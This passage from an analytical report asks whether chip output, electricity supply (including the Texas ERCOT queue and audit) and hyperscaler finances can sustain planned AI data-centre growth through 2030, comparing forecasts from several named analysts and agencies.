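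| Plan or forecast | Stated GW | GW after removing overlap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four largest hyperscalers, growth from 2025 to 2028 | 108 | 108 |
| SpaceX | 10 | 10 |
| Broadcom's programme for OpenAI and Anthropic | 20 | 0–20 |
| Anthropic's Google chips | 3.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **141.5** | **118–138** |

Broadcom supplies Anthropic's Google chips, so the 3.5 GW is probably part of the 20 GW. Some or all of the 20 GW could also be in data centres that the hyperscalers own. SemiAnalysis also discusses the possibility of Microsoft renting 3 GW of SpaceX's 10 GW. If Microsoft did, and counted that capacity as its own, the total would have to fall by another 3 GW.

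If output keeps growing by 79% a year, chip makers will ship enough chips to fill 138 to 197 GW of data centres from 2026 through 2028. China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. Subtracting that share leaves 124 to 178 GW. In the best case, the plans in the table would use two-thirds of the remaining chips. In the worst case, they would need about 11% more chips than remain, leaving none for Oracle, smaller cloud companies or governments.

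The table is incomplete, and some of the hyperscalers' new capacity is for ordinary cloud services that need few accelerators. Some chips made in late 2028 also won't be running by the end of that year. All the plans could still be completed, but only if chip output keeps growing very fast. If growth slowed to 40% a year after 2026, there would be enough chips for only 100 to 144 GW, even before subtracting China's share.

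OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than total chip output for a while by outbidding other users, who still get most AI computing power. Epoch AI warns that the labs may take a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the factories make.

### Two forecasts for the United States

The SemiAnalysis report *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., June 2026) forecasts that American data centres will add 21 GW of capacity in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. If that share holds, worldwide chip output must be about 1.4 times what American sites need. The table assumes that yearly additions grow at a steady rate between the two published figures.

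| Year | New US capacity (GW) | Worldwide chip output needed (GW) | Output if growth continues (GW) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2026 | 21 | 29 | 23–33 |
| 2027 | 30 | 41 | 41–59 |
| 2028 | 42 | 58 | 73–105 |

Chip output is roughly enough for the planned data centres in 2026, at least enough in 2027 and more than enough in 2028. To fill 84 GW of American data centres in 2030, chip makers would have to ship enough for about 117 GW worldwide. That would require growth of 37% to 50% a year from 2026, well below the recent 79%. This comparison is not fully independent, because SemiAnalysis bases its data-centre forecast partly on its own forecast of chip demand.

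The cost is harder to reconcile with forecast spending. 赵 cites a cost of at least $40 billion per gigawatt, so building 84 GW in a single year would cost about $3.4 trillion or more. Goldman expects the six largest spenders to spend a combined average of $1.38 trillion a year from 2028 through 2030 on all the data centres they build worldwide.

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW of installed American capacity in 2030, including everything already running. The SemiAnalysis forecast has twice as much in additions alone, about 236 GW from 2026 through 2030. The two firms may measure capacity differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

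In December 2025 BloombergNEF forecast about 78 GW for 2030. Over the next seven months developers announced another 101 GW of projects, and BloombergNEF raised its forecasts by about 40 GW for 2030 and by 88 GW for 2035. It seems to think developers will build much of what they have announced, but often after 2030.

If BloombergNEF is right and chip output keeps growing at its recent rate, there won't be enough American data centres for the chips. The American share of output from 2026 through 2028 alone would fill 99 to 142 GW of data centre capacity. Buyers would have to send more chips abroad, use them to replace older ones or order fewer.

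Some forecasts are difficult to compare with chip output. Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) starts from only 2.3 GW of AI capacity in mid-2026, but Epoch estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW. Unless most of those chips are in storage, Structure Research must be using a much narrower definition of AI capacity, so its predicted 66-fold increase is little help in estimating how many chips companies will need.

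### When spending rises faster than capacity

A shortage raises prices, so spending can grow faster than computing power. TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion on capex in 2026, up 106%, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, partly because components cost more. The revision adds about $96 billion to spending in 2027, which would buy no extra capacity if higher prices account for all of it.

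These companies spent about $465 billion in 2025. If their capex had grown by 79% in 2026, in line with the power needs of new chips, it would have reached about $830 billion. The other $125 billion of 2026 capex, roughly a quarter of the increase, reflects a higher cost per gigawatt. Goldman's method requires $1.40 of lifetime revenue per dollar of capex, so data-centre owners would need roughly an extra $175 billion to pay for that higher cost.

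This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Capex includes warehouses and ordinary servers, and companies often pay for buildings a year before they install the chips. If the cost per gigawatt has instead risen from S&P Global's $30 billion in September 2025 to Goldman's $42 billion, higher costs explain more than half of the increase. Some of the extra cost pays for better chips. Nvidia's $375 billion of annual sales would fill 15 GW with Blackwell chips but only about 9 GW with Rubin chips, from which Nvidia expects to earn $40 billion per gigawatt. Each gigawatt of Rubin chips should provide much more computing power.

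Memory is the clearest example of rising prices. Some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose by more than 600% in 2025, and those for flash storage rose by more than 300%, according to CNAS. More expensive HBM would add less to total spending than its share of a chip's cost suggests. The four largest American chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, including roughly $30 billion on HBM. If the price of HBM doubled, the same quantity would cost another $30 billion, or about 6% of the nine cloud companies' 2025 capex. The cloud companies' costs could rise by more than that, because chip designers could add their own margin and servers also need ordinary memory.

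Chip shortages help anyone who already owns chips, because rents rise. By April 2026 the rent for an H100, a chip launched in 2022, had risen by about 30% since November, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. But shortages also make new chips more expensive, so new investments need more revenue. An owner who buys during a shortage and rents out the chips after supply has caught up pays a high price and then earns lower rents.

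TrendForce's forecast also casts doubt on the rapid growth in chip output. A 60% rise in spending in 2027 would allow output to grow by 79% only if each gigawatt gets cheaper or other buyers increase their spending much faster. If the cost per gigawatt instead rises by 10%, output grows by about 45%, enough to fill 33 to 48 GW of data centres. That range includes the 41 GW that the American forecast requires, but leaves little room for extra demand elsewhere.

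### More computation per watt

Gigawatts are becoming a poorer measure of what a data centre can do. If chips keep getting 40% more efficient each year, a gigawatt built with 2030 chips will do almost four times as much computation as one built with 2026 chips. A company that needs a fixed amount of computation can therefore use fewer sites. It can also spend less, because computation per dollar has improved at about the same rate as computation per watt, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). But a company that keeps spending the same amount on chips will still need about as many gigawatts to run them.

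The 40% efficiency gain is an average over many years, and some recent chips have fallen short of it. Nvidia's B300 is rated to draw 17% more power than its B200 but has the same computing power on Epoch's measure, which counts calculations on 8-bit numbers. If efficiency didn't improve in 2026 while computing power still grew 2.5-fold, the year's chips would need 32 to 46 GW, and there would be a shortage of data centres rather than chips.

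That measure misses some improvements, such as faster memory. Epoch estimates that the world's computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

Owners can also use new, more efficient chips in existing data centres. A B200 does about 47% more computation per watt than an H100, so an owner who replaces H100s with B200s can get that much more computing power from the same electricity supply, provided the building can cool the new servers.

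## Is there enough electricity, and do the electricity forecasts match the chip forecasts?

The world can generate enough electricity for AI, but developers can often build a data centre faster than grids and power plants can deliver power to it. The best-known official forecast of data-centre electricity use fits the chip forecasts only if chip output almost stops growing after 2026.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours) in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. They used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

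Electricity use outside data centres is growing by far more than use within them. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts total consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025 and 30,700 TWh in 2027, an increase of about 1,050 TWh a year. The agency forecasts that data centres will add 93 TWh a year.

### What 950 terawatt-hours means in gigawatts

A data centre's capacity in gigawatts is the most power it can draw at one moment, while terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the energy it uses over time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would use 8.76 TWh.

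Data centres use much less electricity than they would at full power, partly because owners fill new buildings with servers gradually. The IEA counted 97 GW of installed capacity worldwide in 2024, according to London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025). At full power, that capacity would have used 850 TWh, but actual use was about 415 TWh, or 49% of that. If new data centres run at the same rate, the extra 465 TWh that the IEA forecasts for 2030 would come from about 109 GW of new capacity. Morgan Stanley expects the four largest hyperscalers alone to add that much by 2028.

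Chip output also suggests faster growth. Chip makers will probably ship enough accelerators in 2026 to fill 23 to 33 GW of data-centre capacity. Repeating that every year through 2030 would fill 115 to 165 GW. Even if owners scrapped every AI chip sold before 2026, freeing about 30 GW, the net increase would be 85 to 135 GW. That increase would use the whole 465 TWh if the chips ran at an average of 39% to 62% of full power. Chip output has recently grown by 79% a year, but 465 TWh would allow little further growth after 2026, and even less if ordinary data centres expand too.

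The IEA has kept its forecast close to the 945 TWh it published a year earlier in *Energy demand from AI*, because it expects shortages of equipment and grid connections to hold back construction. Growth in 2025 matched its projections. But its satellite tracking found that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, whereas it forecasts that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres will take five years to triple.

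American forecasts conflict in a similar way. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that US electricity use for all purposes will grow by more than 420 TWh over five years. BloombergNEF forecasts 118 GW of American data centres in 2030, 76 GW more than the IEA counted in 2024. At 49% of full power, the extra 76 GW would use about 330 TWh, which fits within the IEA's forecast growth. SemiAnalysis forecasts 236 GW of additions, which at the same rate would use about 1,000 TWh, far more than the growth the IEA forecasts for all uses.

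National statistics are not yet conclusive. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) found no evidence of explosive growth in US electricity use, which was lower in 2023 than in 2022. Electricity use then grew by 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, but unusual weather explains part of both increases.

### One project, several requests

Utilities base their forecasts on requests to connect to the grid, which greatly exceed what developers will build. A data centre takes two or three years to design and build, while power plants and transmission lines usually take longer. Developers therefore look for the utility that can connect them soonest, and many send requests to several at once.

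Suppose a developer wants one 500-megawatt data centre and applies to four utilities. Each utility has a serious request, but the requests total 2,000 MW for one building. Public-interest groups in a federal regulatory case cited by London Economics said that PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, had no way to check whether a developer had made the same proposal to two of its utilities.

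An early request also costs very little. Developers generally sign a binding contract only after the utility has told them what the connection will cost and when it will be ready. A former Texas utility commissioner said that when a place in the queue is this cheap, "you'll buy queue positions all day long". The IEA points out that even developers who do build often ask for more capacity than they will use.

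Utilities try to correct for this by giving early requests a lower probability, but they have little experience to base the probabilities on. Utilities that own power plants also have a financial reason to accept high forecasts. Regulators let them charge customers for the cost of a new plant plus a return for shareholders, so more construction usually means more profit. If the data centres never arrive, other customers pay most of the cost of the new plants.

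That has happened before. In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System planned five nuclear plants and completed one, because demand fell far short of the forecast. Some customers in the Pacific Northwest are still paying for the unfinished reactors, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026).

The totals are much smaller when utilities ask customers to commit money. American Electric Power, a utility operating in several states, had requests for 190 GW in 2025 but customer commitments for only 24 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global (2025). Britain has a similar excess of proposals. Its 140 proposed data centres would need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

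### The queue in Texas

Large electricity users had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, for 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that the total was about 474 GW by August 2026, roughly 90% of it for data centres. ERCOT's customers have never used more than 85.5 GW at once.

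ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reported that ERCOT's forecasts implied Texas would have to more than quadruple its electricity production within six years. But ERCOT said the forecasts were wrong because of the large number of data-centre requests.

ERCOT used to study requests to connect large loads one at a time. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) explains that regulators wrote this process into formal rules in May 2025. But each new project could invalidate the studies of projects ahead of it, so ERCOT had to keep redoing them.

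In June 2026 regulators approved a new process in which ERCOT studies all eligible requests for at least 75 MW together and divides up the capacity the grid can safely supply (ERCOT, 2026). Developers in the first group, called Batch Zero, must provide financial security and show that they control their site by about June 2027. Some must also disclose any similar requests they have made, which should expose duplicates.

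In Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, ERCOT's chief executive showed lawmakers how the queue looked under the new rules in late July.

| Status of request | Projects | GW |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not eligible: no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |
| Not eligible: developer submitted no technical model | 47 | 20 |
| Eligible, with the amount of power still to be decided | 127 | 114 |
| Eligible, with its category still to be decided | 49 | 25 |
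| Eligible to keep capacity from earlier studies | 150 | 65 |

More than half of the requested capacity failed the first test, and that was before most developers had to commit any money.

On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue. ERCOT stopped approving large data centres to start drawing power and plans to inspect some sites. Developers who had only declared that they had ordered equipment or hired a builder may now have to produce purchase orders and contracts, according to an ERCOT presentation (2026). The results are due on December 10. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that the pause may also delay ERCOT's next long-term forecast.

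There are several rough ways to guess how much of the 474 GW is real. A former Google engineering director said that utilities receive five to ten requests for every data centre being built. POWER's *Batch Zero* reports that BloombergNEF estimated how much data-centre demand the audit could delay.

| Method | GW in Texas |
|---|---:|
| Divide the queue by five to ten | 47–95 |
| Apply American Electric Power's ratio of commitments to requests | 60 |
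| Count only requests eligible to keep earlier capacity | 65 |
| BloombergNEF's estimate of demand the audit could delay | 50 |

These estimates are surprisingly close, but nobody can yet compare them with what developers build. The amount already running is small. In March 2026 ERCOT had approved large users to draw 9.0 GW and had observed 3.9 GW in operation, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's slides.

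### The London Economics test

In July 2025 London Economics, a consultancy, tested the American electricity forecasts against the world's supply of AI chips. It did the work for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group. The calculation had four steps:

1. Add up the data-centre forecasts of grid operators and utilities covering 77% of the American electricity system, using the low forecast where there was a range. These showed growth of 57 GW from 2025 through 2030.
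2. Estimate how much power each chip needs, including its share of cooling, storage and networking. This came to just over 1.5 kilowatts in 2025 and 1.75 kilowatts in 2030.
3. Divide the growth by the power per chip. The United States would need an average of 5.8 million new chips a year, or about 35 million in total.
4. Estimate world chip output. Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped 3.85 million data-centre chips in 2023. London Economics assumed growth of 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year through 2028 and 7.6% a year after that.

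Output over the six years then comes to about 39 million chips, enough for 63 GW. American data centres would need 90% of them. London Economics considered this unrealistic because the United States accounted for slightly less than half of world chip demand, and concluded that the electricity forecasts were too high.

London Economics' forecast of chip supply was far too low. It took its growth rates from the whole semiconductor industry, which also makes chips for phones and cars. AI chips still used only a small share of advanced wafers, so their output could grow much faster than the industry's. The forecast also left out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

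London Economics also assumed too little power per chip. It started from the most efficient AI chip of 2023 and increased power use by about 3% a year. Nvidia's B300 needs 2.4 to 3.5 kilowatts including supporting equipment, so a gigawatt powers far fewer chips than London Economics assumed. Its figures imply that the chips made in 2026 would use about 9 GW, compared with the 23 to 33 GW that now looks likely. Total shipments since the start of 2025 will probably pass its 63 GW in 2027.

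The sum of American forecasts also seems to start too low, with less than 9 GW of data-centre demand in 2024. S&P Global reported that Virginia alone would need about 12.1 GW from the grid in 2025. Some utilities must have left existing data centres out of their 2024 figures. If their later forecasts include those data centres, the 57 GW of growth is too high.

Others have repeated the 90% result as a stronger claim. WRI, an environmental research organisation, described it as 90% of the world's semiconductor output, a total that includes phone and car chips.

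### The test with 2026 figures

The table repeats the comparison using newer estimates of chip output. One column is based on output staying at its 2026 level, and the other on output growing by 40% a year after that, about half the recent rate. The period is 2025 through 2030, except for SemiAnalysis, whose forecast starts in 2026.

| Forecast of US growth | GW | Share of world chip output, no growth after 2026 | Share of world chip output, 40% yearly growth |
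|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Utilities, added up by London Economics | 57 | 31–45% | 15–22% |
| BloombergNEF, compared with the IEA's 2024 count | 76 | 41–59% | 20–29% |
| SemiAnalysis | 236 | 143–205% | 65–94% |

If the United States gets its usual share of the world's AI computing power, about 72%, the utilities' forecasts from 2025 now pass the test easily, even if chip output never grows again. Only the SemiAnalysis forecast depends on chip output continuing to grow quickly.

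Utilities may still be overestimating electricity demand. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) compared their newer forecasts with those of market analysts and judged the data-centre part about 25 GW too high. But BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030 has since risen by more than 25 GW. Duplicate requests for the same data centre can make an individual utility's forecast much too high even when the national total is reasonable, because nobody knows which utility will supply it.

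### Turbines, transformers and on-site gas

Gas plants can run day and night, which suits data centres, but turbines are scarce. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Early that year the wait for a 200-megawatt Siemens turbine was already three years, and another large manufacturer, GE Vernova, had orders stretching into 2028. The chief executive of the power company NextEra said building a gas plant would cost $2,400 per kilowatt, up from $785 in 2022, and that new gas plants were realistically an option only for 2030 or later.

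A turbine needs a transformer to connect it, and London Economics cites an average wait of three years for large transformers, and as long as five in some cases. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and chip packaging among the bottlenecks. WRI cites one analysis that found power constraints were adding 24 to 72 months to data-centre construction.

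Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. They need more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because turbines break down and need maintenance and the data centre's demand varies. The IEA estimates that they need 30% to 70% extra, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators.

On-site plants use the same scarce turbines as other gas plants, so they may not be faster for the industry as a whole. About a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building when the IEA checked. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If that range refers to generating capacity, it could reliably supply only about 9 to 21 GW of data centres.

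### Using less at peak times

A grid needs enough power plants and transmission lines for its busiest hours, so much of its capacity sits idle the rest of the year. A data centre that can cut its use in those hours may not need a new power plant. Shutting down completely for 50 hours a year would reduce its running time by 0.6%. Goldman's target requires $11.6 billion a year from each gigawatt, so a one-gigawatt data centre would lose about $66 million in revenue, far less than the cost of waiting a year for a connection.

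Texas now allows developers to connect before grid upgrades are finished if they let ERCOT reduce their power when nearby transmission lines are overloaded. Developers who build their own generators can count them against the transmission capacity they need.

Flexibility has limits. Pollution rules often restrict backup diesel generators to a few hundred hours a year or less. A landlord who passes electricity bills on to tenants gains little from cutting power, and a tenant with an urgent training run may refuse. If a region is short of electricity for much of the year, cutting use for 50 hours won't be enough.

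Batteries can cover some of the peak without any servers shutting down. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to install 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Many will mainly smooth out sudden swings, because an AI data centre's demand can change by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Batteries have to be recharged, so they can shift electricity from one hour to another but can't replace a power plant.

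### Paying more for power

Epoch AI has argued that electricity is unlikely to stop AI from growing in the United States, mainly because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so companies can afford expensive ways of getting it. Generator costs support this. At $2,400 per kilowatt, the generators for a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $3.1 billion to $4.1 billion, including extra capacity. That is 7% to 10% of the $42 billion that Goldman allows for the data centre itself.

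Getting power sooner is worth even more. On Goldman's figures, a finished gigawatt of data center capacity loses about $900 million for each month it sits idle, after subtracting the running costs it avoids. Generators would therefore pay for themselves, before fuel costs, if they brought that capacity into use four or five months sooner. A developer who knows about a delay early enough can put off buying chips and lose much less.

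This argument is more convincing for one company than for all of them together. A rich company can outbid others for a turbine, but the number of turbines stays the same until manufacturers expand. Higher prices will encourage manufacturers to expand and developers to use batteries or accept power cuts at peak times, but factories and transmission lines take years to build.

Developers also need permission, which money can't buy. When Texas imposed its pause, 17 large projects had completed every step of ERCOT's process except final approval, or would do so by the end of 2026. They planned to increase their combined draw to 6.6 GW over five years, nearly a third of what SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2026 alone. They have to wait until at least mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Local opposition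 has delayed or cancelled projects in other states too.

Electricity is therefore more likely to delay AI's growth than to end it, but the delays could become much longer if chip output keeps growing. At the recent growth rate, the chips shipped in 2028 would need 73 to 105 GW. If the United States took its usual 72% of those chips, it would need to supply them with 53 to 76 GW in a single year. Texas, which has one of the country's fastest-growing grids, added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025.

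## Can investors and the wider economy finance the spending?

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $26 billion more than their businesses brought in after running costs. Investors can probably cover such shortfalls in 2027, but the spending planned for later years depends on profits growing quickly.

### AI investment as a share of GDP

Analysts expect the hyperscalers' capex to rise from 1.4% of US GDP in 2025 to 3.1% in 2027 (forecasts compiled by Slok, 2026, *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*). This comparison is misleading because the companies build data centres all over the world, not just in the US. Some of the capex also has little to do with AI. Amazon's planned $220 billion for 2026, for example, includes spending on robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

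Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) tries to correct for both problems. It starts with the $794 billion that analysts expected American hyperscalers to spend in 2026 and subtracts what those companies spent in 2022, before the boom. It then adds AI spending by other companies, including foreign ones, and uses the locations of announced projects to estimate how much of the total would be in the United States. The result is $1 trillion worldwide and $581 billion in the United States. Dividing the original $794 billion by US GDP would therefore overstate American AI investment by more than a third.

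Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, used official statistics instead and got a lower figure.

| Estimate | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slok | Hyperscalers' worldwide capex as a share of US GDP | 1.4% | – | 3.1% |
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment inside the US as a share of US GDP | – | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Juniewicz | AI data-centre buildings, computers and networking inside the US as a share of US GDP | – | 0.8% (first quarter) | – |
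| Goldman Sachs | Worldwide AI investment as a share of world GDP | – | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Timing explains part of the difference between Goldman and Juniewicz. The four largest hyperscalers spent about $133 billion in the first quarter, less than a fifth of what they expect to spend in 2026. If American AI investment followed the same pattern, Juniewicz's measure would average about 1.1% over the year. The rest probably comes from definitions, since Goldman includes more kinds of company.

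On Goldman's figures, AI investment in 2027 will be about twice as large a share of the American economy as telecoms investment was at its peak of 1.2% in 2000. That would still be well below housing investment, which peaked at 6.6% in 2005, and British railway investment, which reached 7.3% in 1847.

Slok argues that the change in investment's share of GDP matters more than its level, and that AI's increase is larger than housing's was. Hyperscaler capex rises by 2.5 percentage points of GDP from 2023 to 2027, compared with 2.2 points for housing from the mid-1990s to 2005. But Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of hyperscaler capex is in the United States, which would reduce the AI increase to about 1.8 points, less than housing's. Slok is still right that AI investment is growing faster. Counting only the US share, it rises by about 0.6 points a year from 2025 to 2027, while housing rose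 by 0.5 points a year at its fastest.

### Did data centres produce 92% of American growth?

The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That category includes the laptops and accounting software that ordinary businesses buy, as well as data-centre equipment, and the calculation doesn't subtract imports. Many people nonetheless repeated the figure as a claim about data centres.

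Dividing growth in data centre investment by GDP growth overstates data centres' contribution when some of the equipment is imported. Suppose GDP grows by $100 billion and investment in data centres grows by $92 billion, or 92% of that amount, with $60 billion of the extra investment spent on chips made in Taiwan. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians add the full $92 billion as investment and subtract the $60 billion as imports. Data centres therefore contribute $32 billion to growth, and the rest of the economy contributes $68 billion.

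Even a figure that subtracts imports doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without data centres. Some of the builders and electricians would have worked on other projects, and investors would have put some of the money elsewhere.

Later estimates of AI's contribution have similar problems. Earnings Podcasts attributes 1.09 percentage points of growth in the first quarter of 2026, about half the total, to types of spending that AI dominates. It then argues that imported chips make AI's contribution to domestic activity even larger. They make it smaller, because the money paid for them supports production in Taiwan.

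Juniewicz's figures suggest a smaller effect over a longer period. Spending on AI infrastructure rose from almost nothing before 2023 to 0.8% of GDP in early 2026, adding an average of about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth, before subtracting imports. The recent contribution is larger because spending has accelerated. Pantheon found a broad decline in other equipment investment, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*.

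Investment adds to economic growth only by the amount it rises from the year before. Morgan Stanley forecast that five hyperscalers would spend $805 billion in 2026, about double the 2025 total. That increase of roughly $400 billion could add at most 1.2 percentage points to US growth, before subtracting imports and spending abroad. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the forecast implied a boost of about 2.5 points, according to Blockport's *Hyperscaler AI Capex Could Add Up to 3% to U.S. GDP*, but 2.5% is roughly the share of US GDP that the full $805 billion represents.

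For the same reason, AI's contribution to growth can shrink while investment is still rising. Goldman expects American AI investment to rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. If GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, this would add about 0.8 points to growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2028, then nothing if investment stopped growing.

### Where the hyperscalers' cash goes

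Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in (its operating cash flow) minus its capex. The table combines free cash flow figures from 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) with capex figures from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Each operating cash flow except Meta's is the sum of the other two columns. These sums are approximate because some of Amazon's and Microsoft's capex is leased equipment.

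| Third quarter of 2026 | Operating cash flow ($ billion) | Capex ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 45 | 79 | –34 |
| Alphabet | 42 | 51 | –9 |
| Meta | 33 | 35 | –2 |
| Microsoft | 64 | 45 | 19 |
| **Total** | **184** | **210** | **–26** |

Unusual events can distort a single quarter's cash flow. In this one, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine, and Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned because some suppliers delivered capacity late. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies still had free cash flow of $62 billion, 70% less than a year earlier.

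Companies that need cash can start by paying less to their shareholders, and they can also sell shares. Alphabet used to spend more than $60 billion a year buying back its own shares. It has stopped doing so and sold $50 billion of new shares, according to 董's *AI“资本局”* (2026). Meta was selling $35 billion of shares in October as part of a $60 billion plan, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

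Morgan Stanley expects the hyperscalers to spend more than $1.2 trillion in 2027 but generate only about $1 trillion in operating cash flow. The credit-rating agency S&P expects six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to spend more than $1.3 trillion, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). The table uses Morgan Stanley's cash-flow forecast in both columns and an assumed $50 billion for dividends and any remaining buybacks.

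| Hyperscalers in 2027 | Morgan Stanley's capex ($ billion) | S&P's capex ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operating cash flow | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Capex | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Payments to shareholders (assumed) | 50 | 50 |
| **Left to borrow, raise or take from savings** | **250** | **350** |

Investors have already shown that they can lend this much. Hyperscalers sold more than $350 billion of bonds in 2026, according to *OpenAI's doom loop* (Blakeley, 2026). Apollo's *How Much Is $646 Billion?* compares the hyperscalers' 2026 capex with the growth in all US bank lending in 2025, which was about $700 billion. That comparison overstates how much they need to raise, because most of the capex comes from their own cash. The amount they need to raise in 2027 is between a third and half of that growth in lending.

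S&P expects the six companies' free cash flow to stay negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. It also expects them to spend more than $7 trillion from 2025 through 2030. Roughly $2.5 trillion of that falls in the first three years, which leaves about $1.5 trillion a year for 2028 through 2030. If Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 is right, operating cash flow would have to rise by about half from 2027 to 2029 to cover that spending.

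Cloud revenue is growing fast enough to make this plausible. In the third quarter, it rose 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google from a year earlier. But some of the growth comes from labs that pay with investors' money, including money from the cloud companies themselves. Free cash flow includes the labs' payments but doesn't subtract the cloud companies' investments in them, so Amazon's free cash flow improves when Anthropic spends Amazon's investment on using Amazon's computers.

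Accounting choices can also inflate free cash flow. Microsoft recently raised the expected life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. This moved many of its leases into a category that it doesn't count as capex, so its free cash flow looks higher although it owes the same rent.

### How much more can they borrow?

In the first part of 2026, hyperscalers issued 19% of new bonds from financially strong companies outside banking and insurance, up from 2% in 2025, according to Morgan Stanley. Borrowing more will eventually lower their credit ratings and raise the interest they pay.

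Oracle has much less room to borrow than Amazon or Alphabet. In July, S&P cut its rating to BBB–, one step above junk. Many bond funds can't hold junk bonds, so another cut could force investors to sell some of Oracle's roughly $117 billion of dollar bonds. Its long-term bonds already yield between 6.9% and 7.9%. Amazon could lose its AA rating around 2027 if profits don't rise or capex doesn't slow, according to 鲍's *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报* (2026), but it would still be a strong borrower. Alphabet has more room than Amazon.

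锦缎's *AI算力资本开支估算* (2026) estimates that the four largest cloud companies have about $1 trillion in operating cash flow and could reasonably take on nearly $1 trillion in new debt, and concludes that they could support $2 trillion of capex. They could spend that much once, but doing so would use up their room for debt and leave only each year's cash flow to fund later capex. The same borrowing could instead cover a shortfall of about $250 billion a year for four years.

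An older Morgan Stanley forecast shows how quickly these estimates go out of date. It put worldwide data-centre spending at $2.9 trillion from 2025 through 2028, of which the hyperscalers could pay $1.4 trillion from their own cash flow. 赵 lists where the other $1.5 trillion was supposed to come from:

| Source of outside money, 2025–28 | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Private credit | 800 |
| Company bonds | 200 |
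| Bonds backed by leases, loans or property | 150 |
| Other sources | 350 |

Hyperscalers sold far more bonds in 2026 alone than Morgan Stanley had expected data-centre builders to need in four years, although some of the money may have gone to other things. Morgan Stanley's forecast of total spending is also too low. Goldman now expects six companies to spend about $3.1 trillion on AI from 2026 through 2028, more than Morgan Stanley expected the whole world to spend in four years.

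### Private credit

Private credit means loans from investment funds rather than from banks or the public bond market. It often pays for data centres through a separate company that owns the building or the chips and rents them to a technology company.

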